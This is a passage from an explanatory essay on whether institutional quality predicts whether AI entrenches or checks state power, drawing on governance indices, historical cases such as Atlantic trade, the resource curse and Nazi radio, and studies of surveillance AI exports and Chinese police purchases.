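# Does institutional quality predict whether AI entrenches or checks power?

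## What institutional quality, entrenchment and prediction mean here

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify faces in crowds, scan messages, advise judges on bail and flag suspicious contracts. Some of these uses help rulers watch and punish their opponents, while others help auditors, journalists and voters catch officials who steal or break the law. Scholars disagree about which kind of use will have more effect, and about whether the answer differs between countries.

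According to *AI's Political Impact*, the sixth chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), whether AI strengthens accountability or surveillance depends on the institutional context and on how technical capacity is distributed between the state and civil society (the organisations that citizens run outside government). The chapter argues that AI is more likely to reinforce authoritarian habits in countries with weak institutions and little room for citizens to organise. In countries where the law binds the government and civic groups are active, it argues, AI "can strengthen democratic accountability". The second claim is weaker because it describes only what is possible, not what is likely. The chapter supports these claims with examples and with research on who imports surveillance technology, but does not estimate how much institutions matter.

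Other writers reject the premise. Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, argued that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages, which would favour autocracy everywhere. A sceptic could reply that AI changes little, and point out that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, according to V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that scores democracy around the world. Woody Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI erodes the institutions that ought to restrain it, including the courts and the free press (summarised by the Berkman Klein Center in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, 2025).

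(Even the case for autocracy has its doubters. Harari himself, in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, later called dictatorships far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the broader argument that autonomous AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because no secret police can frighten a program into compliance.)

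### Constraints and capacity

Institutional quality means how well a country's rules and public bodies work. It covers both constraints on the executive and state capacity, and countries are often strong in one but weak in the other. Constraints on the executive are the power of courts, legislatures, elections, media and organised citizens to stop or punish a government. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example in taxing, policing or delivering services.

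The World Bank's own report uses "institutions" to mean both capacity and constraints. Its main messages list strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and good schools as things AI needs to raise productivity, so the word mostly means capacity there. In the chapter on politics, it refers to independent judges, data protection laws and oversight bodies, which are constraints. A country can have a lot of capacity and few constraints, or the reverse. The table below gives each country an invented score of 2 or 8 out of 10 on each dimension, and the "single score" is the average.

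| | Low state capacity | High state capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak constraints** | Single score 2. The ruler would like to track opponents, but the police cannot keep the cameras running or link the records. | Single score 5. The police can run the system, and no court or legislature can stop them. |
| **Strong constraints** | Single score 5. Courts and reporters can expose abuse, but the state has trouble running any large system, good or bad. | Single score 8. The state has powerful tools, and other bodies can punish their misuse. |

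Two of these countries score 5, and they are the two a forecaster most needs to tell apart. Surveillance AI (software that automatically identifies or tracks people from cameras or data) is dangerous in the top right cell and mostly unused in the bottom left one.

Countries can also move between cells. The World Bank's chapter describes AI as turning surveillance from a targeted, resource-intensive activity into a persistent one that scales. If so, a ruler in the top left can buy some of the missing capacity, which moves the country to the right while its courts stay as weak as before.

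A constraint also has to work in practice. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, following each from first idea to current use. They expected significant differences between regime types in the features that enable authoritarian practices. They found such features, including gaps in regulation and human review that had become a formality, in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. This makes it harder to infer a country's risk from its regime type. But the study covered only six systems, chosen partly because public documents about them existed, and it deliberately set aside differences in scale and impact. It can show that these features occur in democracies, but not how often they occur or how much harm follows before a court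 steps in.

### Who does the scoring

Nobody observes institutional quality directly. Researchers lean on a few indices, each of which turns somebody's judgement into a number.

In the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, the centre's own analysts score each sizeable independent state from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). The score uses six components that cover how executives gain office, what limits them and how open political competition is. The component on executive constraints is the most relevant here. It runs from 1 ("unlimited authority") to 7 ("parity or subordination"), according to WeSISpedia's *Executive Constraints Concept. Polity IV*. None of the six components measures state capacity. The published dataset stops in 2018, and the US government ended its funding of the project in February 2020, so Polity can describe the institutions that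 existed when AI arrived but not much of what happened afterwards.

V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy) relies on outside experts, typically five or more per country for each indicator, and publishes a range of uncertainty around each score. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 4,200 scholars and experts contribute. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with legislative and judicial checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. The experts rate election-specific indicators only in election years, which limits how far a country's score can fall between elections, even when conditions change fast.

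The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators measure perceptions. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bank combines 35 sources into six scores for over 200 economies. Fourteen of the sources are surveys of households and firms, and the other 21 are expert assessments from development banks, non-governmental organisations and commercial risk-rating firms. Voice and Accountability is close to constraints on the executive, and Government Effectiveness is close to state capacity. The bank refuses to merge the six scores into one because it considers a single number too broad to interpret.

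Keeping the scores separate is sensible, but the information behind them still overlaps. Many sources feed more than one dimension, and since 2025 a single survey question can count towards two, which by itself makes the scores more similar. V-Dem is also one of the 35 sources, so the World Bank's scores agree with V-Dem's partly because they use its data. The 2025 revision also dropped 27 political indicators that lacked a well-documented link to economic development or reflected things outside a government's control. One of them was the right to assemble peacefully. Its removal is a drawback for a study of cameras and protest, although Jiang and colleagues report that the affected scores with and without the 27 indicators correlate at 0.99.

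The indices agree fairly well across all countries, but *Relationships between democracy measures* shows that they can disagree about a single case, using the United States as its example. Recent US scores fell steeply on both V-Dem and Polity, but the two differ on how weak the remaining checks are. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for the country fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which ranked it 51st of 179 countries, and Nord and colleagues found that legislative constraints had lost a third of their value. The Center for Systemic Peace scored the country 0 on the Polity scale from January 2025, "at the cusp of autocracy", with executive constraints at 1, the lowest category. A forecast would therefore assume some working checks if it started from V-Dem's scores, but none if it started from Polity's.

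*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, offers a more systematic comparison. It sorts countries with Polity but tracks changes over time with its own index, built from NELDA, a dataset on national elections. The NELDA index records whether the opposition could run without harassment, whether the media were biased, whether the vote was peaceful and whether monitors attended. Across countries, the two measures correlate at 0.348. The correlation drops to 0.178 after subtracting each country's own average, which leaves only changes within countries over time. Squaring these correlations shows that the measures share about 12 per cent of their variation across countries and 3 per cent within them. A rise in a country's Polity score is therefore a very weak guide to whether its elections improved on the NELDA index. This doesn't mean that either index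 is faulty, since Polity hardly moves from year to year and elections are only one constraint among several.

Researchers sort countries into mature democracies, weak democracies and autocracies by choosing cut-offs on an index, so a country's class also depends on the cut-off. Beraja and colleagues define autocracies and weak democracies as countries below 6 on Polity in one place and below 7 in another, while the Polity Project suggests 6 as the start of democracy. The United States scored +5 at the end of 2020 and +8 in 2021, so by either cut-off it had stopped being a mature democracy by the end of 2020 and became one again in 2021.

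### Power over whom

Entrenching power means making rulers harder to remove, resist or hold to account. Checking power means making abuse by rulers or their officials easier to detect, stop or punish. Rulers and officials have different interests, so a system that restrains officials may strengthen rulers.

Suppose a president's office installs software that tracks every payment by every district administration. Clerks who used to skim money from school budgets now get caught. Citizens are better off, and in the ordinary sense the software checks abuse. But the president can now also see which governor pays contractors friendly to the opposition and which one is slow to carry out an unpopular order, so it is harder for officials to quietly refuse. A study that measured only theft would record a success and miss this increase in the president's power. Sania and colleagues count the centralisation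 of administrative data, and its use for policing and political punishment, among the features that enable authoritarian practices.

Who runs the software matters as much as what it detects. Transparency International Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation, runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to flag irregular tenders in the public procurement system and passes complaints to regulators and law enforcement. If the president's office ran the same program and no one else had access, it could choose whose irregularities to pursue. This is why the World Bank's claim mentions technical capacity as well as institutions.

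A technology's purpose can also change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used phone tracking it had developed for counterterrorism to trace infections, and legal challenges followed. The World Bank's chapter warns that developing countries often lack the courts, privacy regulators and active civil society to contest such a change.

### Three ways to predict

"Institutional quality predicts what AI does to power" can mean that it predicts which governments adopt AI, how much AI affects power once they have it, or how institutions change afterwards. Researchers call these selection, interaction and feedback. Each claim needs different evidence, but people who argue about AI and autocracy often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

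Interaction is the one that answers the main question. Its usual form is an equation:

outcome = a + b·technology + c·institutions + d·(technology × institutions)

The outcome is a score from 0 to 100 for how entrenched a ruler is. Technology is 1 if the country has the system and 0 if it does not. Institutions are measured only by constraints on the executive, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and all the countries compared have high-capacity governments. In this model, a is the score with neither technology nor constraints, b is the technology's effect where there are no constraints, and c is the effect of strong constraints where there is no technology. The interaction, d, is how much the technology's effect changes when constraints go from none to strong.

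Take invented values: a = 60, b = 10, c = −40 and d = −15.

| | Without the technology | With the technology | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak constraints (0)** | 60 | 60 + 10 = 70 | +10 |
| **Strong constraints (1)** | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 + 10 − 40 − 15 = 15 | −5 |

The effect at any level of constraints is b + d × institutions. In this example it changes sign two-thirds of the way up the scale, where 10 − 15 × ⅔ = 0. The technology entrenches the ruler below that point and checks him above it.

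If d is not zero, institutions matter, but the World Bank's claim is true only if the effect also changes sign between weak and strong constraints. With b = 20 and the same d, the effect would be +20 under weak constraints and +5 under strong ones. Strong institutions would reduce the effect, but AI would still favour rulers everywhere, much as Harari feared. If AI changes little, b and d are both close to zero. Research on the same Huawei equipment in autocracies and democracies is an attempt to estimate d for an earlier technology.

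Selection can produce a large gap between adopters and other countries even when the technology has no effect. In an example using the first set of numbers, eight of ten countries with weak constraints adopt, as do two of ten with strong constraints. The adopters average (8 × 70 + 2 × 15) ÷ 10 = 59, and the others average (2 × 60 + 8 × 20) ÷ 10 = 28. Attributing the whole 31-point gap to the technology would greatly overstate its true average effect on entrenchment over the twenty countries, which is 2.5 points. If the technology had no effect, the gap would still be 24 points, because more entrenched rulers adopted more often.

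Comparing the same country before and after it adopts AI would reduce selection bias, but this is difficult because most countries' democracy scores have barely changed in ten years. Much of the variation in institutions is between countries, where selection bias is greatest.

A single score for institutions can hide where AI entrenches the ruler, as the same example shows when extended to countries with low state capacity. Suppose that the technology has no effect there under weak constraints but lowers entrenchment by 15 points under strong ones, because journalists and auditors can use it and the state cannot. The four effects are then 0 (weak constraints, low capacity), +10 (weak, high), −15 (strong, low) and −5 (strong, high). An analyst who has only the average of the two dimensions has to pool the middle two groups, which have the same score, and gets −2.5. The estimates are then 0,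 −2.5 and −5 as the score rises, a mild, reassuring slope that doesn't show the +10 in countries with weak constraints and high capacity.

Feedback is another problem for the equation, which treats institutions as fixed. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, the technology can change them. Suppose a country with strong constraints adopts the system, which over some years weakens those constraints from 1 to 0.7. The ruler's score becomes 60 + 10 − 40 × 0.7 − 15 × 0.7 = 31.5, up 11.5 points from 20 before adoption. Had the constraints stayed at 1, the score would have fallen by 5 points. To detect this effect, a researcher has to score the institutions before the technology arrives and keep scoring them afterward, preferably with an index that reflects changes in them.

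## How earlier shocks changed power under different institutions

The World Bank argued much the same about the internet a decade before it did about AI. Its *World Development Report 2016* held that digital technology brings broad benefits only alongside "analog complements": rules that let new firms compete, workers with the skills to use the technology, and institutions that hold governments accountable to citizens. The bank warned that where governments are unaccountable, the internet gives officials more control over citizens without giving citizens much more influence over them.

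Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argued more broadly in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology amplifies the intentions and abilities people already have but cannot supply the ones they lack. Computers help a school with good teachers but do little for one whose teachers stay at home. Applied to government, this amplification thesis predicts that the same system will make an accountable state more accountable and a repressive state more repressive, widening the gap between them.

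The thesis is easy to believe partly because it is hard to refute. Whatever happens after a technology arrives, someone can say that it amplified an existing intention. A fair test needs a record of the starting conditions that doesn't depend on the outcome, and a shock that hit several countries with different institutions or one country under different rulers. Economists have studied a few shocks from before AI that come close to meeting these requirements.

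### Atlantic trade after 1500

Around 1500, European sailors opened sea routes to the Americas and around Africa to Asia. The new trade brought large profits to several monarchies, some of which limited their rulers more than others. In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) followed 24 European countries from 1300 to 1850 and asked where the trade led to stronger constraints on rulers. They scored each country on Polity's seven-point scale of executive constraints. They used Polity's own scores for 1800 and 1850 where these existed, and scored earlier dates themselves, mainly from a historical encyclopedia. They measured a country's starting institutions by its average score for 1400 and 1500.

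Their explanation depends on who received the profits from Atlantic trade. English monarchs tried to raise revenue by granting trade monopolies, but Parliament blocked many of these grants, so individuals and small partnerships carried on most of the trade. British profits from the Atlantic were negligible before 1575 but had reached about £500,000 a year by the third quarter of the seventeenth century, when £10,000 made a person very rich. Merchants used part of these profits to fight the crown. The Earl of Warwick, who made at least £50,000 from privateering in a single year, used his fortune against Charles I in the Civil War. In 1688 merchants gave William of Orange perhaps £800,000, enough to pay for a sizeable army.

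In Portugal the crown owned the spice trade, and the navy also served as the merchant fleet. The Spanish crown ran its colonial trade through a single house in Seville. The profits went mainly to the monarch and his allies, and no group outside the court grew rich enough to challenge him. France fits this pattern less well because Protestant merchants profited from the early Atlantic trade, but the crown defeated them and then kept much of the overseas trade as a royal monopoly.

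Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) describe a general mechanism by which people who have power in practice, for instance because they are rich or armed, use it to change the rules so that they later have legal power too.

The estimated effect of Atlantic trade on constraints on the ruler depended strongly on how constrained the ruler was at the start. In a trading country that started at 1, the bottom of the seven-point scale, the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.001, with a standard error of 0.12). Each extra point on the starting score added 0.44 to the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of trade. That logarithm rose by 3.74 between 1500 and 1800. A trading country that started at 3, as the Netherlands did, would therefore have gained 0.44 × 2 × 3.74 = 3.3 points more than one that started at 1. Weighting countries equally instead of by population reduces the 0.44 to 0.26 and the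 difference to 1.9 points.

This is roughly what Toyama's thesis predicts, since there was nothing to amplify at the bottom of the scale. The feedback also strengthened constraints, whereas Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to weaken them.

But the evidence is thinner than it looks from the 192 observations, because only five countries (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) count as Atlantic traders, and the interaction depends on comparing two of them with the other three. A change of scorer may also explain part of the result. Up to 1750 the traders' gain in constraints over other countries is too small to distinguish from zero, and it then jumps to about 2 points in 1800, when Polity's scores begin to replace the researchers' own. Because trading was partly a choice, Acemoglu and colleagues also replaced the list of traders with the length of Atlantic coastline relative to land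 area. On that measure the gain is already clear by 1700, so the change of scorer can't be the whole explanation.

(They also point out that the new institutions were oligarchic. Some of the merchants who restrained the king traded in slaves, and the rules they won protected people like themselves. Kings became easier to stop, and most other people gained no say.)

### Natural resources and the level at which the harm disappears

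Resource wealth has accompanied fast growth in Botswana and Norway but slow growth in Nigeria and Zambia. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik) tests whether institutions explain the difference. It measures economic growth, so it cannot show directly who gained power. But it estimates the level of institutional quality at which resource wealth stops harming growth, and a forecaster would want a similar threshold for AI.

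In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running a firm and fighting over the income from resources. Weak courts and corrupt officials favour those who fight, called grabbers, so a rise in resource income draws people out of production. Each firm that closes leaves the others with fewer customers, which makes running a firm less profitable and leads more people to quit. National income can then fall by more than the new resources add. If a producer gets as large a share of the resource income as a grabber does, nobody gains by switching to grabbing, and more resources make the country richer.

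Institutional quality in the model is a producer's share of that income relative to a grabber's, from 0 to 1. The level a country needs in order to avoid grabbing is

resource income ÷ (resource income + total profits if every entrepreneur runs a firm)

With resource income of 20 and potential profits of 80, the country needs an institutional quality of 0.2. If resource income doubles to 40, it needs 0.33 (40 ÷ 120). Institutions that cope with a small windfall may therefore fail under a large one. Only a quality of 1, where grabbing pays no better than producing, is enough for a windfall of any size.

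To test the model, Mehlum and colleagues used data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They measured resources by primary exports as a share of national income in 1970. For institutional quality they averaged five ratings, also from 0 to 1, based on data from Political Risk Services, a commercial risk-rating firm. The ratings cover the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government will repudiate contracts. The estimated effect of resources on annual growth is

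−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

A country whose primary exports are larger by 10 per cent of national income grows 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly if its institutional quality is 0.5, because (−14.34 + 15.40 × 0.5) × 0.1 = −0.66. At a quality of 0.8, it grows 0.20 points more slowly. The effect falls to zero at 14.34 ÷ 15.40 = 0.93, a level that only 15 of the 87 countries reached, among them the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. Even at the maximum score of 1, the country grows only 0.11 points faster. Institutions therefore matter a great deal in this estimate, but for most countries better ones would have reduced the loss without producing a gain.

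The threshold itself is shaky. Mehlum and colleagues ran other versions of the test, and dividing the coefficients in the same way gives very different answers:

| Version | Countries | Effect on growth (q = quality) | Penalty disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| All primary exports | 87 | −14.34 + 15.40q | 0.93 |
| Minerals only | 87 | −17.71 + 29.43q | 0.60 |
| All primary exports, without Africa | 59 | −10.92 + 11.01q | 0.99 |

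A country that scores 0.7 is safe according to the minerals estimate but well short of safe according to the other two. The interaction has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 28 in the main version, and it is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level without the African countries. Better institutions go with less harm in every estimate, but only the direction of the effect should be carried over to another technology.

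Minerals do more damage under weak institutions than primary exports in general, probably because they are easier to loot than farmland. Boschini (2012), in *The Resource Curse and its Potential Reversal*, also treats the harm as depending on both the kind of resource and the institutions. A single threshold of institutional quality for all resources averages over differences between goods such as diamonds and coffee, and a single threshold for AI would do the same for uses such as face recognition and tax software.

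The equation also treats institutions as fixed. Mehlum and colleagues defend this by citing earlier work that found that resource wealth has at most a weak effect on institutional quality. But they also mention the Congo, where income from copper and diamonds helped the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko stay in power. A companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006), considers what follows if resources do change institutions. Countries with bad institutions would then suffer a "double resource curse", because the windfall would weaken the institutions that determine how much harm it does.

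### Good behaviour and real constraints

Of the five ratings in that index, the one for bureaucratic quality mostly measures state capacity, while the one for the rule of law is closer to a measure of constraints on the executive. The average cannot show whether capacity or constraints protect a country. *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, by Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and colleagues (2004), raises a deeper problem. It argues that an institution is supposed to be a lasting rule about what a government can do, but the usual measures record what governments have done.

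They criticized measures including the expropriation ratings from Political Risk Services and Polity's score for executive constraints, so their objection applies to both the resource study and the Atlantic one. A dictator who chooses to leave private property alone earns a good expropriation rating. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew was a safe place to invest, although few people there could have stopped Lee if he had changed his mind.

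This matters even more for a forecast than for history. Suppose two countries both score 0.95, above the 0.93 threshold, but judges in the first regularly overturn unlawful seizures of property, while the ruler of the second has never seen a reason to seize any. If a windfall or a new way of watching opponents makes abuse more rewarding, only the first country has anything to hold its ruler back.

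Mehlum and colleagues address a related worry, that growth improves institutions rather than the reverse. They cite work that predicted institutional quality from things recent growth could not have altered, such as latitude and the share of people who speak a European language. The interaction still appeared. When the predictor was the death rates of early European settlers, the sample shrank and some of the estimates lost significance. None of this answers Glaeser and colleagues, because the institutional measure being predicted is still a rating of behaviour.

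Reading the law is not enough either. Glaeser and colleagues found that written rules, such as those on constitutional review and judicial independence, predicted growth poorly. They concluded that education and the choice of policies matter more than institutions. A defender of institutions could reply that written rules are an even worse measure, since the Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and of the press. Better evidence would be a list of cases in which a court or legislature refused something the government badly wanted and the government gave way, but no index used in these studies is built like that.

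This objection applies less to the Atlantic study because its starting scores describe 1400 and 1500, before the trade began. Still, the people who assigned those scores knew how English and Spanish history had turned out. Acemoglu and colleagues got very similar results with three sets of scores from other economists, which is reassuring about their coding, but those economists also knew the later history.

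### Radio in Germany

A general score can also miss the one institution that matters for a particular technology. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared parts of Germany with and without access to radio. While the Weimar government was broadcasting political news in its own favour, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations switched to pro-Nazi material for the campaign before the March election, the last competitive one, and radio then helped the Nazis.

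The transmitters and most of the listeners were the same as before. Yet a prediction of radio's effect on the Nazi vote based on a 1930 score of German institutions would have had the direction of the effect wrong by 1933.

Constraints on power were collapsing generally in those same weeks, so control of radio may not explain everything. A decree of 28 February 1933 suspended press freedom and other civil liberties. The decree applied to areas with and without radio, so it cannot by itself explain why radio made a difference to their votes. But because of this collapse, nobody can say what a Nazi broadcast would have achieved in a country whose courts and newspapers still worked.

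The Weimar government had also made the switch easy. It already used radio to promote its own views, and little protected the stations from whoever formed the next cabinet. An independent public broadcaster would hardly have changed Germany's score on a general index of institutional quality, but it might have mattered more for radio than anything else the index measures. The effect of Ukraine's procurement software also depends on who runs it.

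Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities after the Nazis had consolidated their rule. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had historically been high, and the propaganda backfired where it had been low. This is amplification in Toyama's sense, but the broadcasts amplified listeners' beliefs, which no index of institutions measures.

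### Rulers who refuse a technology

These studies look at what happens once a country already has the trade, the mines or the transmitters. Rulers can also keep a technology out, and *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models when they will. A technology that makes a country richer gives its ruler more to tax. In the model, a ruler may still refuse it because it can also make the ruler easier to replace, for example by enriching rivals or by gathering discontented workers in cities.

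The model works as follows:

1. A new technology would multiply output by α, which is greater than 1, at no cost. The ruler decides whether to adopt it.
2. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace the ruler. If he has adopted, this cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of μ, the advantage he has from being in office. If he has blocked the technology, it falls within half a unit of γμ instead. The number γ is at least 1, and it measures how much of the advantage the technology would destroy.
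3. Citizens replace the ruler if they would be better off with a new one. A new ruler always adopts. A ruler who has adopted therefore falls only if replacing him costs less than nothing (because he is incompetent, say), while a ruler who has blocked falls if the cost is below α − 1, the gain that his successor would bring.
4. The ruler's chance of survival is thus ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both kept between 0 and 1. He adopts if α times his chance with the technology is at least as large as his chance without it.

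Suppose that the technology raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and that γ is 3.

| Advantage in office (μ) | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he blocks | Value of adopting (1.1 × survival) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.77 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.10 | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage adopts because citizens will probably throw him out if he doesn't. A ruler with a very large advantage adopts because nothing can dislodge him and he can collect more tax. A ruler with an advantage in between blocks adoption because he is safe as long as nothing changes. With these numbers, blocking is his better choice when his advantage, μ, is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

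This is a problem for any simple link between institutions and technology. An equation with a single interaction term fits a straight line, which here would run through the adopters at both ends and miss the blockers in the middle.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's extended model, rulers are more likely to block innovation when they draw a large income from the old order, such as rents from land that serfs work. They are less likely to do so when a more advanced foreign power might invade.

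Russia seems to fit the pattern of rulers blocking industry when they fear it will weaken them. Under Nicholas I, between 1825 and 1855, Russia built only one railway line because the government feared that industry and mobile workers would threaten the monarchy. The government changed its mind after losing the Crimean War, and industrialisation did then bring unrest, ending in the revolution of 1905. In Austria, Emperor Francis turned down a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". British and, later, German landowners were secure enough to let industry grow. Japan's rulers industrialised after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

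These stories are persuasive, but they are a weak test of the model because nobody measured μ in advance. Acemoglu and Robinson count the British aristocracy as highly entrenched and the tsar, an absolute monarch, as moderately entrenched, but it would be easy to argue the reverse if Russia had built railways and Britain had not. They describe their reading of the history as speculative and ask for independent measures of political competition.

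The model also assumes that a new technology never adds to the ruler's advantage in office, since γ cannot fall below 1. That assumption suits railways and factories better than it suits a police archive. If γ were below 1, the technology would increase any advantage the ruler has. By the same formula, blocking it would then never improve his chances, and every ruler would adopt it, secure or not. Any difference between adopters and other governments would have to come from something outside the model, such as the price, the skill to run the system, or a court that forbids it.

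## Which governments buy surveillance AI, and what it does to protest

Few rulers have a political reason to refuse surveillance AI, because it is less likely than a railway to lead to their overthrow. Records of international sales show which governments buy it and when. Its effects are easier to study inside China, where researchers can match police contracts with local protests.

### Who buys from whom

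Customs statistics have no category for AI, so Beraja and colleagues built their own record of the trade. They started from *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 report in which Steven Feldstein indexed countries' use of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled the index, which the report describes as a snapshot. The report's bibliography has 1,300 references covering 75 importing countries, but only 313 references describe an international deal. Beraja and colleagues then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the report and of surveillance AI companies listed in a commercial database. Software picked out likely deals and research assistants checked them. The resulting dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing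 ones. Chinese firms made 250 of the sales and American firms 215.

This record depends on what companies and journalists chose to publish, so it omits secret purchases. It also counts a small contract the same as a citywide system, because the price is known for only about 5 per cent of deals.

The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies. Mature democracies are those that score at least 7 on Polity.

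| Deals per importing country | Mature democracies (48) | Weak democracies and autocracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies signed more than twice as many surveillance AI deals as other governments, so a forecaster can infer little about how a government rules from the purchase alone.

Mature democracies are also richer and buy more advanced equipment of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods linked to other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. After adjusting for each country's economic output and distance from the seller, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import these other goods from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller,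 at half a point. Beraja and colleagues describe autocracies and weak democracies as "more likely to import surveillance AI", which is true relative to their imports of the other goods. These governments were about as likely to buy surveillance AI as mature democracies of similar economic size.

The choice of supplier differs much more between regimes. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after subtracting the tiny difference for its other frontier exports. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, about 2 to 42 points. The estimate for American exports was −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

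Export bans by American companies do not explain the contrast, because it predates them. Three of the 23 American firms in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had adopted such bans, the earliest in 2018. Before then, American sales already leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points, and Chinese sales leaned away from them by about 17. Chinese aid doesn't explain the contrast either, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI.

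China's customers also differ from other countries in ways besides regime type. Beraja and colleagues ran the same test on 167 other characteristics, one at a time, by splitting countries at the median. High energy production (29 points) and a large labour force (24 points) went with larger increases in Chinese surveillance AI sales than weak institutions did (22 points), and a large population went with a similar increase (21.5 points). China's customers tend to be both populous and undemocratic, and testing the characteristics separately cannot show how much of the 22 points comes from each.

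### Buying in a year of unrest

Beraja and colleagues compared the timing of camera purchases with political unrest, because a government that wants cameras for traffic or burglary has no particular reason to buy them in a year of unrest. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world.

In autocracies and weak democracies, a one standard deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal for Chinese surveillance AI in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls used. There was no comparable increase two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. In mature democracies, the same-year estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

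A forecast based on institutions depends on the difference between the two groups' estimates, which is 13 to 17 points, or 2 to 2.4 times its standard error. This is decent evidence that institutions affect when governments buy surveillance AI, but a few unusual countries could change the result.

The data also have two limitations. They are annual, so they cannot show whether the protest or the purchase came first within a year. They also count 12 kinds of event as "unrest", including official investigations and expressions of disapproval, many of which cameras could not prevent.

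Still, autocracies and weak democracies appear to buy surveillance AI for control. Their imports of Chinese weapons rose similarly in years of unrest, but their imports of China's other frontier technologies did not, and Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not change.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that governments facing unrest turn to Chinese surveillance AI in particular, because they find no such response for American exports. The evidence that the response is specific to Chinese AI is weaker than it sounds, because the American estimates are too imprecise to show whether American sales respond to unrest. Those estimates are positive and larger than the Chinese ones, at 0.11 to 0.24, but their standard errors are about 0.14 or 0.15.

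### Elections in the countries that bought

Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest also saw their elections deteriorate more between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Purchases one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 in the NELDA election index, a large change given that the index has a standard deviation of only 0.6 across such countries. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no consistent decline.

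Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar fall, of 0.54 to 0.68, but the standard errors were much larger. If the American result is real, the importing government's direction matters more than its supplier's nationality.

None of this shows that the cameras damaged the elections. Beraja and colleagues suggest instead that both may result from one drive for political control, in which a government buys surveillance tools and weapons while it also rigs or disrupts the vote. On that reading, a purchase during unrest is a warning sign even if the equipment never works. (They also found that heavy buyers rarely became democracies, but from very small numbers.)

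Most of the decline in the index comes from the parts that record whether elections were peaceful and whether monitors could attend. The part on fair competition shows no clear change. The measure of peaceful elections counts riots and protests after the vote, so a country with a lot of unrest will tend to score badly on it regardless of what its police have bought. Controlling for total unrest reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When Beraja and colleagues counted only "smart city" deals, in which the government is explicitly the buyer, the estimated decline shrank to about 0.2 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

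### What police software did to protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how unrest in China affected government purchases of facial recognition AI, and how those purchases affected later unrest. They used the GDELT database to locate 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. In a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

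A prefecture (the level of government between a county and a province) with one standard deviation more unrest bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. But prefectures with more unrest may also differ in other ways that lead their police to buy software, such as fast growth or an ambitious mayor.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. On a day when people are protesting in other parts of China, a thunderstorm can change the odds of a protest in one city for reasons unrelated to its police budget. The method has three steps:

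1. Take 18 weather measurements from the nearest station, combine them with each other and with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day, and let a statistical procedure select the combinations that best predict local unrest.
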